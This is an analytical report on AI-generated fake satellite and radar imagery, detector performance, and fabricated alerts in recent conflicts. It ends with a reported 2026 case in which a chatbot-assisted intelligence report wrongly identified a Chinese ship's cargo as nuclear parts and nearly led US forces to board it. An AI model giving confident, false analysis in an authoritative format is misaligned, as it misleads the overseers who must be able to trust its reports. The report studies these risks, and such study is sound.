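A forger can use a generative model to make a false image, recording or signal, but still needs another way to get it into a trusted channel. Researchers test how convincing such material is by showing it to people or running it through detection software. Much of this work concerns satellite images, which governments use to watch missile bases and troop movements, and which journalists and private analysts can now also buy.

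### The first fake cities

In 2021 Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and four colleagues made false satellite images of Tacoma, a city near Seattle. According to the university's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021), their software learned what Seattle and Beijing look like from above, then applied each city's appearance to a map of a Tacoma neighbourhood. The Seattle version had low buildings and greenery, while the Beijing version had taller buildings that cast dark shadows. Both had much the same streets as the real neighbourhood. A casual viewer might have blamed the odd colours on poor image quality.

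Zhao's team wanted to learn how to detect such fakes. In 2019 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US military, had already implied that AI-manipulated images could be a severe threat to national security.

The first detectors did well. *Geo-DefakeHop* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Zhao's detector had an F1 score of 83 per cent, a measure that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The paper's own detector scored above 95 per cent, even on shrunken, compressed or noisy images. It looked for errors in very fine detail, which people rarely notice and the generators of the time reproduced badly. Such a detector may stop working when a new generator gets the detail right.

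In a 2022 survey, *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images*, Abady, Cannas and colleagues found that many forensic tools made for ordinary photographs perform poorly on satellite images. Unlike ordinary photographs, many satellite images include infrared and other wavelengths that people cannot see, and providers process them heavily before release. Some of this processing makes it hard to say whether an image is real or synthetic. Software that removes clouds, for example, fills the gap with something the sensor did not record. The researchers argue that users should know when this has happened, even if nobody meant to deceive them.

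### What people notice

*Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann, 2024) describes a small experiment in which four people viewed 836 overhead images of places such as those in American cities. They judged 75 per cent of the real images to be real, along with 57 per cent of the fakes from the most successful of three methods and 33 per cent from the least successful. Given an equal mix of real images and the best fakes, they would have been right about 59 per cent of the time, a little better than guessing. None of them was a trained image analyst, and only one person judged each image.

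For a larger study, *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*, Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues (2024) chose nuclear power plants because only about 400 exist, so a generator has few examples to learn from. They asked 447 people, recruited online, to rate images from 1 (unrealistic) to 5 (realistic). Real images averaged 3.75 and the best set of fakes 3.50. However, the ratings only loosely indicate how well the fakes would deceive people. One generator scored 3.45 although many of its images did not show the plant from a satellite's viewpoint, which the raters had not been asked to consider.

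The fakes became less convincing when the researchers required a particular layout of buildings, and their average ratings fell to between 2.29 and 3.02. The researchers concluded that it was still "very difficult to control specific details". This would be a serious problem for someone forging a warning, because a false image of a known missile base needs the right buildings in the right places, and analysts probably have older images to compare it with. But the generator dates from 2022, and newer ones may follow instructions better.

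The same study found that automatic measures of image quality were misleading. Across the sets of images, the standard score tended to be higher where people's ratings were lower, with a correlation of −0.91. A new generator's record score is therefore weak evidence that its images would deceive anyone.

Some researchers make false satellite images for peaceful purposes. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues, 2024) describes images of an imaginary nuclear plant, made for an exercise on checking compliance with arms control agreements. On close inspection, the images had simplified streets, asymmetrical buildings and some inconsistent shadows. The team had not yet produced infrared or radar versions, or a series showing the plant changing over time. An intelligence agency may have all of these for a real site, so a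 forger who had made one convincing image would still have much more to fake.

### Detectors and unfamiliar fakes

Generators of satellite images keep improving, and some of their makers worry about misuse. *GeoCore-9B* (2026), which introduces a large model for producing such images, warns of "geographical deepfakes" and calls for detectors made specifically for satellite imagery.

*Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, November 2025) compared two types of detector for AI-made images, using 138,064 examples. Convolutional neural networks mainly examine small local patterns, while vision transformers can also relate distant parts of an image, which may help them notice a repeated patch of forest or a disconnected road. The transformer was right 95.11 per cent of the time and the best convolutional network 87.02 per cent. The convolutional network sometimes mistook real images of deserts and cloudy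 ocean for fakes because those scenes had so little structure.

The transformer's score does not measure how well it would handle images from a new generator. The test images came from two older collections, one of them Zhao's, and Yerzhanuly also used both for training, so the transformer had learned to recognise the work of particular generators.

The fakes in the older collections are also rather easy to detect. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found blurring, warped objects and even website logos in them. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset*, responded with a trial collection of 60 images that were prepared more carefully, half of them real.

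In *GDD* (November 2026), Arndt, Dias and colleagues presented a much larger collection, the Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset. Its 18,410 images include real ones from six sources, fakes from eight recent generators, and real images that the team partly altered. The team trained five detectors on five of the generators and three of the real sources, then ran three tests. The first used new images of the same kinds, the second used fakes from the other three generators, and the third combined those fakes with real images from the other three sources. Half of the images in each test were fake, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

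| Detector | Familiar generators and sources | New generators | New generators and sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

The two best detectors made about one mistake in a hundred on familiar material and nearly one in five when both the generators and the sources were new. The test with new generators and sources is the closest to what an analyst would face, because a forger can use a generator that the detector's makers have never seen.

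Many of the errors were real images labelled as fake. Co-SPY mislabelled 272 of 333 real images from one new source, even though they came from the same satellites as some of its training images. Across the detectors, the most difficult images from this source included cloudy or low-contrast scenes and landscapes without buildings or trees. Missile bases and test ranges are often in such landscapes, so a detector could label a real image of one as fake, which would help a government that wanted to dismiss the evidence. Increasing the contrast reduced these errors for two detectors but slightly increased them for DINOv3-sup, the most accurate detector in the hardest test.

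Detection rates also varied widely between generators. DINOv3-sup caught 324 of 333 fakes from one new generator but only 101 of 333 from another, and no detector caught more than 58 per cent of the second generator's fakes. A forger might choose a generator because its fakes are hard to detect, so the average results probably overstate how well these detectors would cope with a deliberate deception.

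In another experiment, Arndt and colleagues trained the same five detectors on each of four collections in turn, then tested them on all four. The table shows the detectors' average results, with real and fake images weighted equally.

| Training collection | Accuracy on the same collection | Accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| FSI (Zhao's images) | 99% | 60% |
| DM-AER | 90% | 64% |
| RSFAKE-1M | 94% | 63% |
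| Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset | 90% | 71% |

Some detectors did no better than guessing outside their training collection. After training on Zhao's images, AIDE identified every image in that collection's test correctly but scored between 41 and 61 per cent on the other three. Variety in the training images seems to matter more than quantity. RSFAKE-1M has a million images, but detectors generalised better after training on the Oak Ridge collection, which is about 2 per cent as large. In the hardest test, a version of DINOv3-sup built on general web images also outscored one built on satellite images, with 82 per cent against 77.

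These tests all used wholly generated images. Someone who alters part of a genuine photograph does not have to reproduce a known site, because most of the image is real. The Oak Ridge team therefore also tested software that marks the altered area. After training on an older collection, the software had an F1 score of 95 per cent on that collection but only 27 per cent on the new one. When trained on the new collection, it scored 80 per cent on that collection but only 41 per cent on the older one, whose AI-made changes came from different generators.

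Better general-purpose detectors may narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar fakes. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that was trained on images from a single generator but averaged 97 per cent across seven benchmarks and never fell below 95. On images collected from everyday online use, most rival detectors scored between 46 and 75 per cent. If the new detector worked as well on satellite images, the Oak Ridge results would soon look too pessimistic, but good results on ordinary photographs do not always carry over. In the Oak Ridge team's hardest test, existing versions of AIDE and Co-SPY trained on general images scored between 55 and 73 per cent.

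### What an alert is worth

In the hardest Oak Ridge test, DINOv3-sup passed 93 per cent of real images and caught 72 per cent of fakes. Suppose that an agency uses it to screen 10,000 images, of which 1 in 100 is fake. The detector flags 72 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 7 per cent of the 9,900 real images, which is 693. The share of alerts that are correct is:

72 ÷ (72 + 693) ≈ 0.09, or 9 per cent.

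Most of the detector's alerts would be false because fakes are rare, just as Bayes' rule implies that most missile alarms are false because attacks are rare. The detector could still help analysts decide which images to examine first, since only about 0.3 per cent of the images it did not flag would be fake. But an analyst who treated every alert as proof of forgery would discard nearly ten real images for each fake.

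Nobody knows what share of the images reaching an intelligence agency is fake, and the figure of 1 in 100 is only an illustration. A dramatic image that appears online during a crisis deserves more suspicion. If half of such images were fake, 91 per cent of the detector's alerts would be correct, but 23 per cent of the images it passed would be fake. If all the fakes came from the generator that DINOv3-sup handled worst, 43 per cent of the images it passed would be fake. A pass from the detector would then give little reassurance to a government considering acting on an image.

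### Synthetic radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images are harder to imitate than photographs. The strength of a radar echo depends on the radar's wavelength, the viewing angle, and the shape and material of the reflecting object, so the same building can look different from another direction. Every image also has a grainy pattern called speckle. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the research and found that most generative models incorporated little of this physics. Researchers mainly want synthetic SAR images for training recognition software, because real examples are scarce in many specialised applications.

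By April 2026 a team at China's National University of Defense Technology had a model that could produce a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image of almost any place from its coordinates. In *HuiYanEarth-SAR*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the model's images on 24 people with varying experience of SAR, only two of whom were expert interpreters. The two experts mistook about 35 per cent of the model's images for real ones, compared with 15 per cent of images from other generators. They also mistook 33 per cent of real images for fakes.

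The two experts could often tell the model's images from real ones, since they accepted about 67 per cent of the real images as real but only 35 per cent of the generated ones. Liu and colleagues argue that the experts struggled, because the share of generated images they accepted (35 per cent) was similar to the share of real images they rejected (33 per cent). But experts who could not tell the difference would have accepted roughly the same share of each group. The evidence that they could is tentative, because each session used 12 images, about half of them from the new model, so the result may rest on only a dozen judgements of its images.

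The model also has limits that matter for military warning. Each pixel covers ten metres of ground, and the team says the images lack enough detail to show individual buildings properly. A mobile missile launcher would be about two pixels long. The model relies on yearly geographic data, so it cannot represent rapid changes such as a spreading flood. An analyst watching for an attack mostly looks for rapid changes, such as whether the launchers at a base have left since yesterday.

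Other models generate images of smaller objects. *PriSAR* (2026) presents a model that makes SAR images of aircraft and outperformed an existing generator on several measures of image quality. Two of these measures were designed for ordinary photographs, so the paper describes them as "supportive evidence rather than standalone proof of SAR realism". *A Task-Driven and Quality-Assured Agent Framework for SAR Data Generation* (2026) cautions that an image may look plausible but conflict with its metadata (the record of how and when the sensor took it) or be physically wrong in ways that are hard to see.

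A government with its own radar satellites is better placed to find such errors than a journalist who has only the finished image. Abady and colleagues explain that a SAR satellite measures both the strength of each echo and its phase, the position of the returning wave in its cycle. Some downloadable products keep only the strength, and Liu's model imitates one of these. Huang and colleagues found that generators had difficulty reproducing the properties that specialists study by comparing phase between images. A fake that looks right on a screen could therefore fail a check against data that include phase.

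### Radar echoes, radio signals and voices

Developers can also train generative models on the individual echoes that missile-warning radars measure, on radio emissions or on recorded speech, but the results for satellite images are a poor guide to how convincing those fakes would be. Detectors learn the flaws of a particular kind of material, and the Oak Ridge tests show that they often perform poorly even on a different collection of satellite images.

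Military radio is often noisy, which could hide small flaws in a cloned voice. But an analyst can compare an intercepted message's frequency, call signs and perhaps the transmitter's position with earlier traffic. An official who receives a phone call in a cloned voice can't make most of those comparisons. Experiments in which volunteers listen to clean recordings would not show how well either deception would work on someone who had listened to the same commander for years. Intelligence agencies seldom publish how well their own staff and software detect such deceptions.

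Delivering false data to a working military sensor is a separate obstacle that none of the image studies tested, so their results apply most directly to fabricated reports.

### Analysts with other sources

In most of these experiments, a person or a program saw one image at a time and had no other information. An intelligence analyst normally knows which satellite took an image and how it arrived, and can compare it with earlier images, intercepted messages and reports from people on the ground. The analyst may also be able to ask for another image of the same place.

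In 2021 Chen and colleagues thought that checking images against other satellites would take government analysts far too long. This has become easier as the number of satellites has grown. By 2024, according to Hoster and colleagues, about 700 imaging satellites were in orbit, and some groups of them could photograph a site again after roughly 20 minutes. Analysts could therefore expose a false image of troops gathering at a border over several days, provided that the weather is clear or a radar satellite is available. New photographs would arrive too late to check a warning of a missile that will land in ten minutes, although warning staff would rely on infrared satellites and radar in that case.

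Laboratory tests may also underestimate a determined forger. Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues randomly chose the images to be rated, whereas a forger could make hundreds, discard the poor ones and release the best when officials already expected bad news. Asking people whether a single image looks real cannot measure the effect of this selection and timing, or of the analyst's other sources. A more realistic experiment would give trained analysts a mixture of true and forged reports, their usual sources and a deadline, then record what they told their superiors.

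## Fabricated images and alerts in recent conflicts

Between 2022 and 2026, people spread false reports of attacks, battle damage and radiation during several conflicts involving nuclear-armed states. Some of these fakes drew around a million views or more, and a few appeared in newspapers and on television news. There is no public evidence that any of them entered a missile warning system or led a government to change the readiness or position of its forces.

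| Fake | Origin | Known reach | Exposure | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dirty bomb" claim, October 2022 | Russian state media and officials | Four NATO defence ministers and the world's press | Same day, by governments | Joint rejection; inspections in Ukraine |
| Video of Pakistan's military spokesman, May 2025 | Unknown | About 1.2 million views for the two most popular posts | By fact-checkers; timing unclear | None reported |
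| Recording of a Pakistani nuclear alert, May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
| Image of craters at Adampur airbase, May 2025 | Pro-Pakistan social media users | Over a million views | By an independent analyst; timing unclear | India published a photograph of the weapon supposedly hit |
| Memo about a radiation leak in Pakistan, May 2025 | Unknown | Viral on X; no figure | About a day, by the ministry | Pakistan and nuclear inspectors denied a leak |
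| Image of a destroyed US radar, 2026 | *Tehran Times* | Over 950,000 views | By researchers; timing unclear | None reported |
| Alerts on Ukrainian phones, 1 November 2026 | Hackers | An app with 6.6 million users | Shortly afterwards, by the air force | Denial; app suspended |
| Alerts on Russian phones, 2 November 2026 | Hackers | At least ten regions | Same day, by the ministry | Ministry confirmed the hack |

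### Russia's dirty bomb claim, October 2022

On 23 October 2022, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that Ukraine was preparing to set off a dirty bomb or a small nuclear weapon on its own territory and blame Russia. According to Detector Media, the agency cited only unnamed sources in various countries. Ukrinform's *Russian media, officials spreading disinformation about Ukraine's plans to use 'dirty bomb'* noted that the article carried two dates a month apart. This may have been a slip, or someone may have prepared the text earlier.

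The same day, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his counterparts in the United States, Britain, France and Turkey. General Valery Gerasimov, the head of the armed forces, then gave the same warning to Britain's military chief, according to the NZ Herald. The claim therefore reached decision-makers directly, rather than through a sensor or a newsroom, but they knew who was making it, which helped them judge it.

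The American, British and French governments rejected the claim in a joint statement that same Sunday, according to AFP's *Analysts say Moscow's 'dirty bomb' claims just a diversion* (2022). At Ukraine's request, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visited three sites. Its head said the results so far showed no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, EA WorldView reported. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations nevertheless demanded a Security Council meeting, and Russian officials were still repeating the story in November, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated*.

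AI probably had little to do with this. Drollette, summarising Polina Sinovets's argument, mentions deepfakes, but reports from the time describe a news article, telephone calls and a letter, none of which requires a generative model. The case is better evidence of how governments react to a false intelligence claim.

Western officials did not believe the story, but according to Reuters they feared that Russia was creating a pretext for escalation. Clark (2022) wrote in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 23* that Russia more likely wanted to intimidate NATO and press Ukraine into concessions. A fabricated warning that fools nobody can still raise tension, because the people who hear it have to work out why the other side is spreading it.

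Alarm also arose from Russian military conversations about using nuclear weapons, which the United States had intercepted, according to *Six Days in October*, an article from the American research institute CSIS. The article calls the crisis possibly the most dangerous nuclear crisis in decades. The closest thing to a change in posture came from Russia itself. NZ Herald reported that at a briefing by the general in charge of radiation defence, Russian forces were said to be ready to work in "radioactive conditions". Russia had no reason to believe its own story, so any such preparations would have been part of the deception or of a real plan.

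### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, an attack in Indian-administered Kashmir killed 26 civilians. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India struck nine sites on 7 May, and the two countries then exchanged drone, missile and artillery fire until 10 May. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* that rumours flourish in such crises because people want news before anyone can confirm it and official accounts are incomplete or contradictory. India, for example, did not confirm until June that it had lost fighter jets.

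The best-documented AI fake of the conflict was a video that appeared on 8 May, in which the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit that India had shot down two Pakistani jets. ISD, a research group that tracks disinformation, found in *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) that the two most popular posts on X had about 825,000 and 365,000 views. Both came from verified accounts, and neither had a Community Note, a user-written correction. Radio Free (2025) reported that news outlets published stories based on the video and later deleted them. The fact-checking site BOOM traced the footage to a December 2024 press briefing and had the digital forensics specialist Hany Farid analyse the audio.

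A false claim that India had destroyed the port of Karachi spread even further without depending on AI. One post received 2 million views within days, and other users supported the story with footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia. At least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on the port. On 9 May the port's official account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, so anyone who checked the rumour there would have found apparent confirmation. The port later blamed the post on hackers.

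India knew whether it had attacked Karachi's port, and Pakistan could inspect the port, so neither government had to rely on social media. The danger was that angry citizens might demand retaliation for an attack that had not happened. But the rumour did not prevent a ceasefire, which began the day after the port's false announcement.

Pro-Pakistan users also posted a satellite image with two craters at Adampur, an Indian airbase, as proof that Pakistan had destroyed an S-400 air defence battery there. Damien Symon, an independent analyst of satellite images, found that someone had edited the image. A European satellite image of the base from 11 May, after the ceasefire, showed no crater. The Indian government rebutted Pakistan's claim by releasing a photograph of an S-400 at Adampur, which revealed something about a sensitive weapon. Officials said this was probably the first time India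 had publicly released a picture of the system, according to IANS's *India exposes Pakistan's S-400 lies with one picture from Adampur*.

In June, Symon examined another image said to show a destroyed S-400 radar, this one at Bhuj. According to NDTV, the dark patches were oil stains or spilled fuel in a vehicle yard, and the image dated from before the fighting. A detector for AI-made images should classify such an image as real, because only the caption was false.

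The fake most relevant to nuclear escalation is also the least documented. *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025), an opinion article by a doctoral researcher in Islamabad, describes fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. It says that people shared the audio widely after India struck Nur Khan airbase on 10 May, and that the fakes caused panic across the region. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (Beaty, 2025) also mentions such a clip. Neither article names the commander, gives an audience figure or identifies who exposed the recording. Beaty's article appeared two months later and may not be independent confirmation. ISD searched for the most popular false claims on X between 6 and 11 May, and its published examples do not include the clip. The clip may have spread on private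 messaging services, but the claim of panic has little support.

If the recording did circulate, it was potentially more dangerous than the fakes about battle damage, because it was harder to check. India could look at a port or a runway for damage, but to find out whether a Pakistani commander had given a secret order, its analysts would have had to rely on indirect signs, such as activity at missile bases. Those signs might have been ambiguous during a war.

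After the ceasefire, people also forged evidence of nuclear accidents. A memo dated 13 May described a radiation leak in northern Pakistan, and social media users connected it with Kirana Hills, where Indian news outlets had reported nuclear installations. BOOM and Soch Fact Check reported that the memo was full of grammatical mistakes and mentioned a hospital that does not exist. Digital Rights Foundation's *Fact-check* (2025) reported that Pakistan's climate ministry disowned the memo the next day. On 15 May the IAEA said that, based on the information available to it, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked. *Fact Check* (Naik, 2025) reported another forgery, supposedly from India's nuclear regulator, that described a radiation hazard at an Indian military site after a missile strike.

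If the memos had appeared during the fighting, either country might have concluded that the other had hit a nuclear site. Investigators can disprove such a claim quickly if they have instruments at the site. IAEA's *Update 306* (2025) reports that when social media posts alleged a rise in radiation at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant one night in 2025, IAEA staff stationed there measured normal levels the next day. The agency based its reply about Pakistan on what others had told it or what it already knew.

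Public corrections during the May crisis were patchy. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) examined 437 misleading posts on X and found Community Notes on only 73 of them, or 17 per cent. In ISD's examples, notes took between ten minutes and more than 20 hours to appear, if they appeared at all. Even ten minutes is longer than a missile's flight between the two countries. Military staff would not wait for a note on X, but journalists and the public might have no better way to check a post.

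### The Iran war, 2026

AI-made material was much more prominent in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran than in the early Israel-Hamas war. False posts in the earlier war relied more on old or miscaptioned footage, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). In the first two weeks of the Iran war, the New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos, which together reached millions of people, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The figure is a minimum, because it counts only the fakes that reporters found.

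Most of these fakes favoured Iran, according to the analytics company Cyabra, though this does not show who made them. One video seemed to show missiles hitting Tel Aviv. After Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln*, AI-made pictures of a burning ship spread online. The US government said the attack had failed and the ship was undamaged. President Trump accused Iran of using AI as a "disinformation weapon" and, without evidence, accused Western media of coordinating with Tehran. The head of the US broadcasting regulator threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war.

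#### The radar in the wrong country

The *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X, claiming they showed that Iran had destroyed an American radar in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) established that both images showed a US naval base in Manama, the capital of Bahrain. Reports differ on the base's location because the newspaper's caption was wrong. The "before" picture was a genuine Google Earth image from February 2025, and the "after" picture was an AI-altered version of it.

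Researchers noticed that the cars in one row were in the same positions in both pictures, according to a report by the AFP news agency in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The post had more than 950,000 views, and copies in several languages brought the total into the millions. Neither DW nor AFP reports how much time passed before the post was exposed.

Iran did attack the base in Bahrain, and the New York Times published genuine satellite images of the damage. The fake "after" picture was poor evidence of how much damage Iran had done, but an analyst who recognized it as fake would have been wrong to conclude that nothing had happened.

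#### False sources and trusted suppliers

Some forgers imitated the people whom the public relies on to check such claims. An account on X used the logo of MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images, and posted a fake picture of a burning Qatari refinery. The real company had warned in February that it had no account on X, and the fake account eventually disappeared. Other accounts posed as independent open-source investigators. Readers who had learned to wait for an expert might therefore have trusted these forgeries.

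Suspect images also reached newsrooms through ordinary commercial picture agencies. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* removed several images from its Iran coverage because they were very likely AI-generated. They came from the agency SalamPix and entered German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. Other affected outlets included *Die Zeit*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Stern* and the broadcaster WDR. According to The Decoder, an Iranian photographer admitted passing on pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling them.

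The German case is evidence that a fake can enter a trusted channel without anyone hacking it. Each customer relied on checks that an earlier supplier had done badly or not at all. An intelligence service that buys images or reads the press could face the same problem, although it would usually have other sources to compare them with.

#### A shortage of real images

Genuine satellite images became harder to get while fake ones multiplied. Planet Labs, which operates the largest fleet of Earth observation satellites, extended its delay on high-resolution images of Iran, the Gulf states and allied military bases from four days to two weeks. Another large supplier, Vantor, blocked images of American and allied bases. The Decoder reported that both companies told the Washington Post they were not acting on government orders. According to DW, satellite companies wanted to prevent anyone from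 using their images to choose military targets.

This was a real benefit, but the restrictions also made fakes harder to expose. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual investigations at the Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that they significantly delayed verification. Even if a satellite can photograph a base several times a day, the pictures are little help to a journalist who must wait two weeks for them. Governments with their own satellites depended much less on these companies, so the shortage probably mattered most to the public and to countries without their own.

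A company can settle a question quickly if it has a recent image and is willing to use it. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, pictures circulated that seemed to show the main terminal on fire. Vantor's own images helped confirm that the pictures were fake, according to Dawn.

The spread of fakes also gave people an excuse to reject real evidence. A US attack killed more than a hundred girls at a school in Minab, Iran. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video evidence, told the Reuters Institute that Iranian opposition media and accounts abroad dismissed verified images of the victims as AI-generated or recycled. They made remarks such as that the lighting looked too good, but offered no forensic evidence. By the time investigators confirmed that the images were real, the accusation had spread widely.

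Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch said the fakes had slowed his team's investigations of possible war crimes but had not changed how it conducted them. His experience supports Herbert Lin's argument that forgeries can do harm by taking up analysts' time. It is unknown whether the fakes also delayed military intelligence staff.

### Google Earth's image generator, July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Google added an AI image generator to Google Earth that let users choose a real place and describe what they wanted to see there. Google suggested uses such as planning buildings or picturing Pompeii before the eruption. Within a few hours, researchers had made false images of bomb craters, nuclear power plants, fires, mass protests and crowds of refugees. Matt Korda, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, placed an imaginary Russian missile silo beside a real one and invited readers to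 tell them apart. Another image showed fires on and around Kharg Island, an Iranian island in the Persian Gulf (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*).

Google replied that it blocked harmful subjects and put an invisible watermark in every image, though a watermark helps only if the viewer checks for it and the check works. After strong criticism from journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts, Google withdrew the feature on 31 July. It said the withdrawal was temporary while it worked on stronger safeguards.

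People testing the tool made these examples, so they show what it could produce, not that anyone used it to deceive. They still matter because each image started from a real place, so the user did not have to reproduce the layout of a known site. But a government that regularly photographs Russian missile fields would probably have noticed the months of construction a new silo requires.

Withdrawing the feature removed a convenient tool, but people can still make fake aerial images without it. In April, more than three months before Google Earth offered the generator, social media users shared a fake aerial picture of a destroyed US base in Kuwait. The picture contained the watermark of Google's AI tools, according to Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online*.

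### False alerts in Ukraine and Russia, November 2026

At about 10.48 p.m. on 1 November 2026, an app that Ukrainians use for air raid warnings began sending false alerts of radiation, chemical attack, street fighting in Kyiv and a strike by Russia's Oreshnik missile, which can carry a nuclear warhead. The app had 6.6 million active users at the start of the year (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*), but it is not known how many received the alerts.

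Kyiv residents had reason to take a warning seriously because a six-day local ceasefire in southern Ukraine was expiring and the authorities expected another large Russian attack. The messages came through a familiar app in its usual voice, but they were in Russian, and official Ukrainian warnings must be in Ukrainian. The air force soon announced on Telegram that there was no radiation threat and that Russia appeared to have hacked the app. All-clear messages followed shortly after each alert, and the developers suspended the service. Residents who spoke to reporters were calm, according to AsiaOne's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026).

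About three hours later, users of the Russian emergency ministry's app received a message that nuclear warheads were heading for every region. It told them to store three weeks of food and take shelter in their cellars. Identical warnings appeared in at least ten regions and on some of the ministry's social media channels, according to The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026). The text contained profanities and named a Ukrainian interceptor drone as the carrier. The ministry confirmed the hack and said its sirens, text messages and broadcasts were unaffected.

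A previously unknown group called Hitcore Corp claimed the Ukrainian hack, and a Kyiv-based group called DC8044 claimed the Russian one. Reuters could not verify who was responsible for either. Antoniuk describes the second hack as retaliation for the first. If so, one false nuclear warning provoked another within hours, although there was no sign of a military response.

Antoniuk, AsiaOne and The Insider do not mention AI in connection with either hack. The attackers needed access to the apps more than a convincing forgery, and the Ukrainian app's own voice made the messages sound authentic. In 2023, hackers had already interrupted Russian broadcasts with false air raid warnings and sent a nuclear bomb warning to some users of an Israeli rocket alert app.

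The hacks changed what the public heard but not what military sensors detected. Other official channels were still working, so authorities could correct the messages quickly. In Hawaii in 2018, by contrast, the correction was slow to reach people's phones. An attacker who disabled the other channels at the same time could cause much more confusion.

### Evidence of effects on military forces

The known official responses to these fakes were denials, inspections, new photographs, suspended apps and political accusations. A large military response, such as dispersing bombers or moving many missile launchers, would probably have been reported, because foreign governments and satellite companies watch for such movements. The lack of any such report is reasonable evidence that none of the fakes caused a response on that scale. It is much weaker evidence that none caused smaller steps, such as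 calling staff to a command post or moving a patrol aircraft.

Researchers can count a video's views but seldom learn whether it appeared in an intelligence briefing. A commander who raised readiness after a fake spread might have done so for other reasons. India and Pakistan were already firing at each other when fakes spread in May 2025, and Ukraine was preparing for a real attack on the night of the false alerts.

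A government that had acted on a fake would also have reasons to hide the mistake, to avoid embarrassment and to keep an adversary from learning which deception had worked. The NSA's study of the Gulf of Tonkin intelligence became public 41 years after the air strikes. If a fabricated image or recording influenced a military decision in 2025 or 2026, the records that would prove it are probably still secret.

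## False findings from AI-assisted intelligence analysis

An AI error reportedly moved military forces in spring 2026, which none of the fakes that spread between 2022 and 2026 is known to have done. During the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that an analyst had produced the intelligence report with a chatbot's help and that its central claim was false.

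### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts.

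The false claim seems to have arisen at this point, since no published account suggests that the manifest or the intercepts were forged. Analysts normally have more reason to believe a public source and an intercepted message when the two agree. Here, one program had interpreted all the material, so a single mistake could make the sources appear to agree. The same could happen in a missile warning centre that has already combined its sensor data.

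The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers have some reason to trust that format, because an analyst once had to weigh the sources to write such a report. A language model can produce the same layout and confident prose without that work. The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, and it made the AI's role harder to recognise than it would have been in a raw chatbot answer. The report probably didn't mention AI prominently, since officials discovered its role only when they examined the report closely.

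Commanders treated the report as accurate. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's sourcing for each detail. Four people described the plans to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military then called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage.

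It is unclear what prompted the closer look. If a rule required officials to review the original intelligence before any boarding, the safeguard worked, although very late. If one officer happened to become suspicious, the outcome depended on luck.

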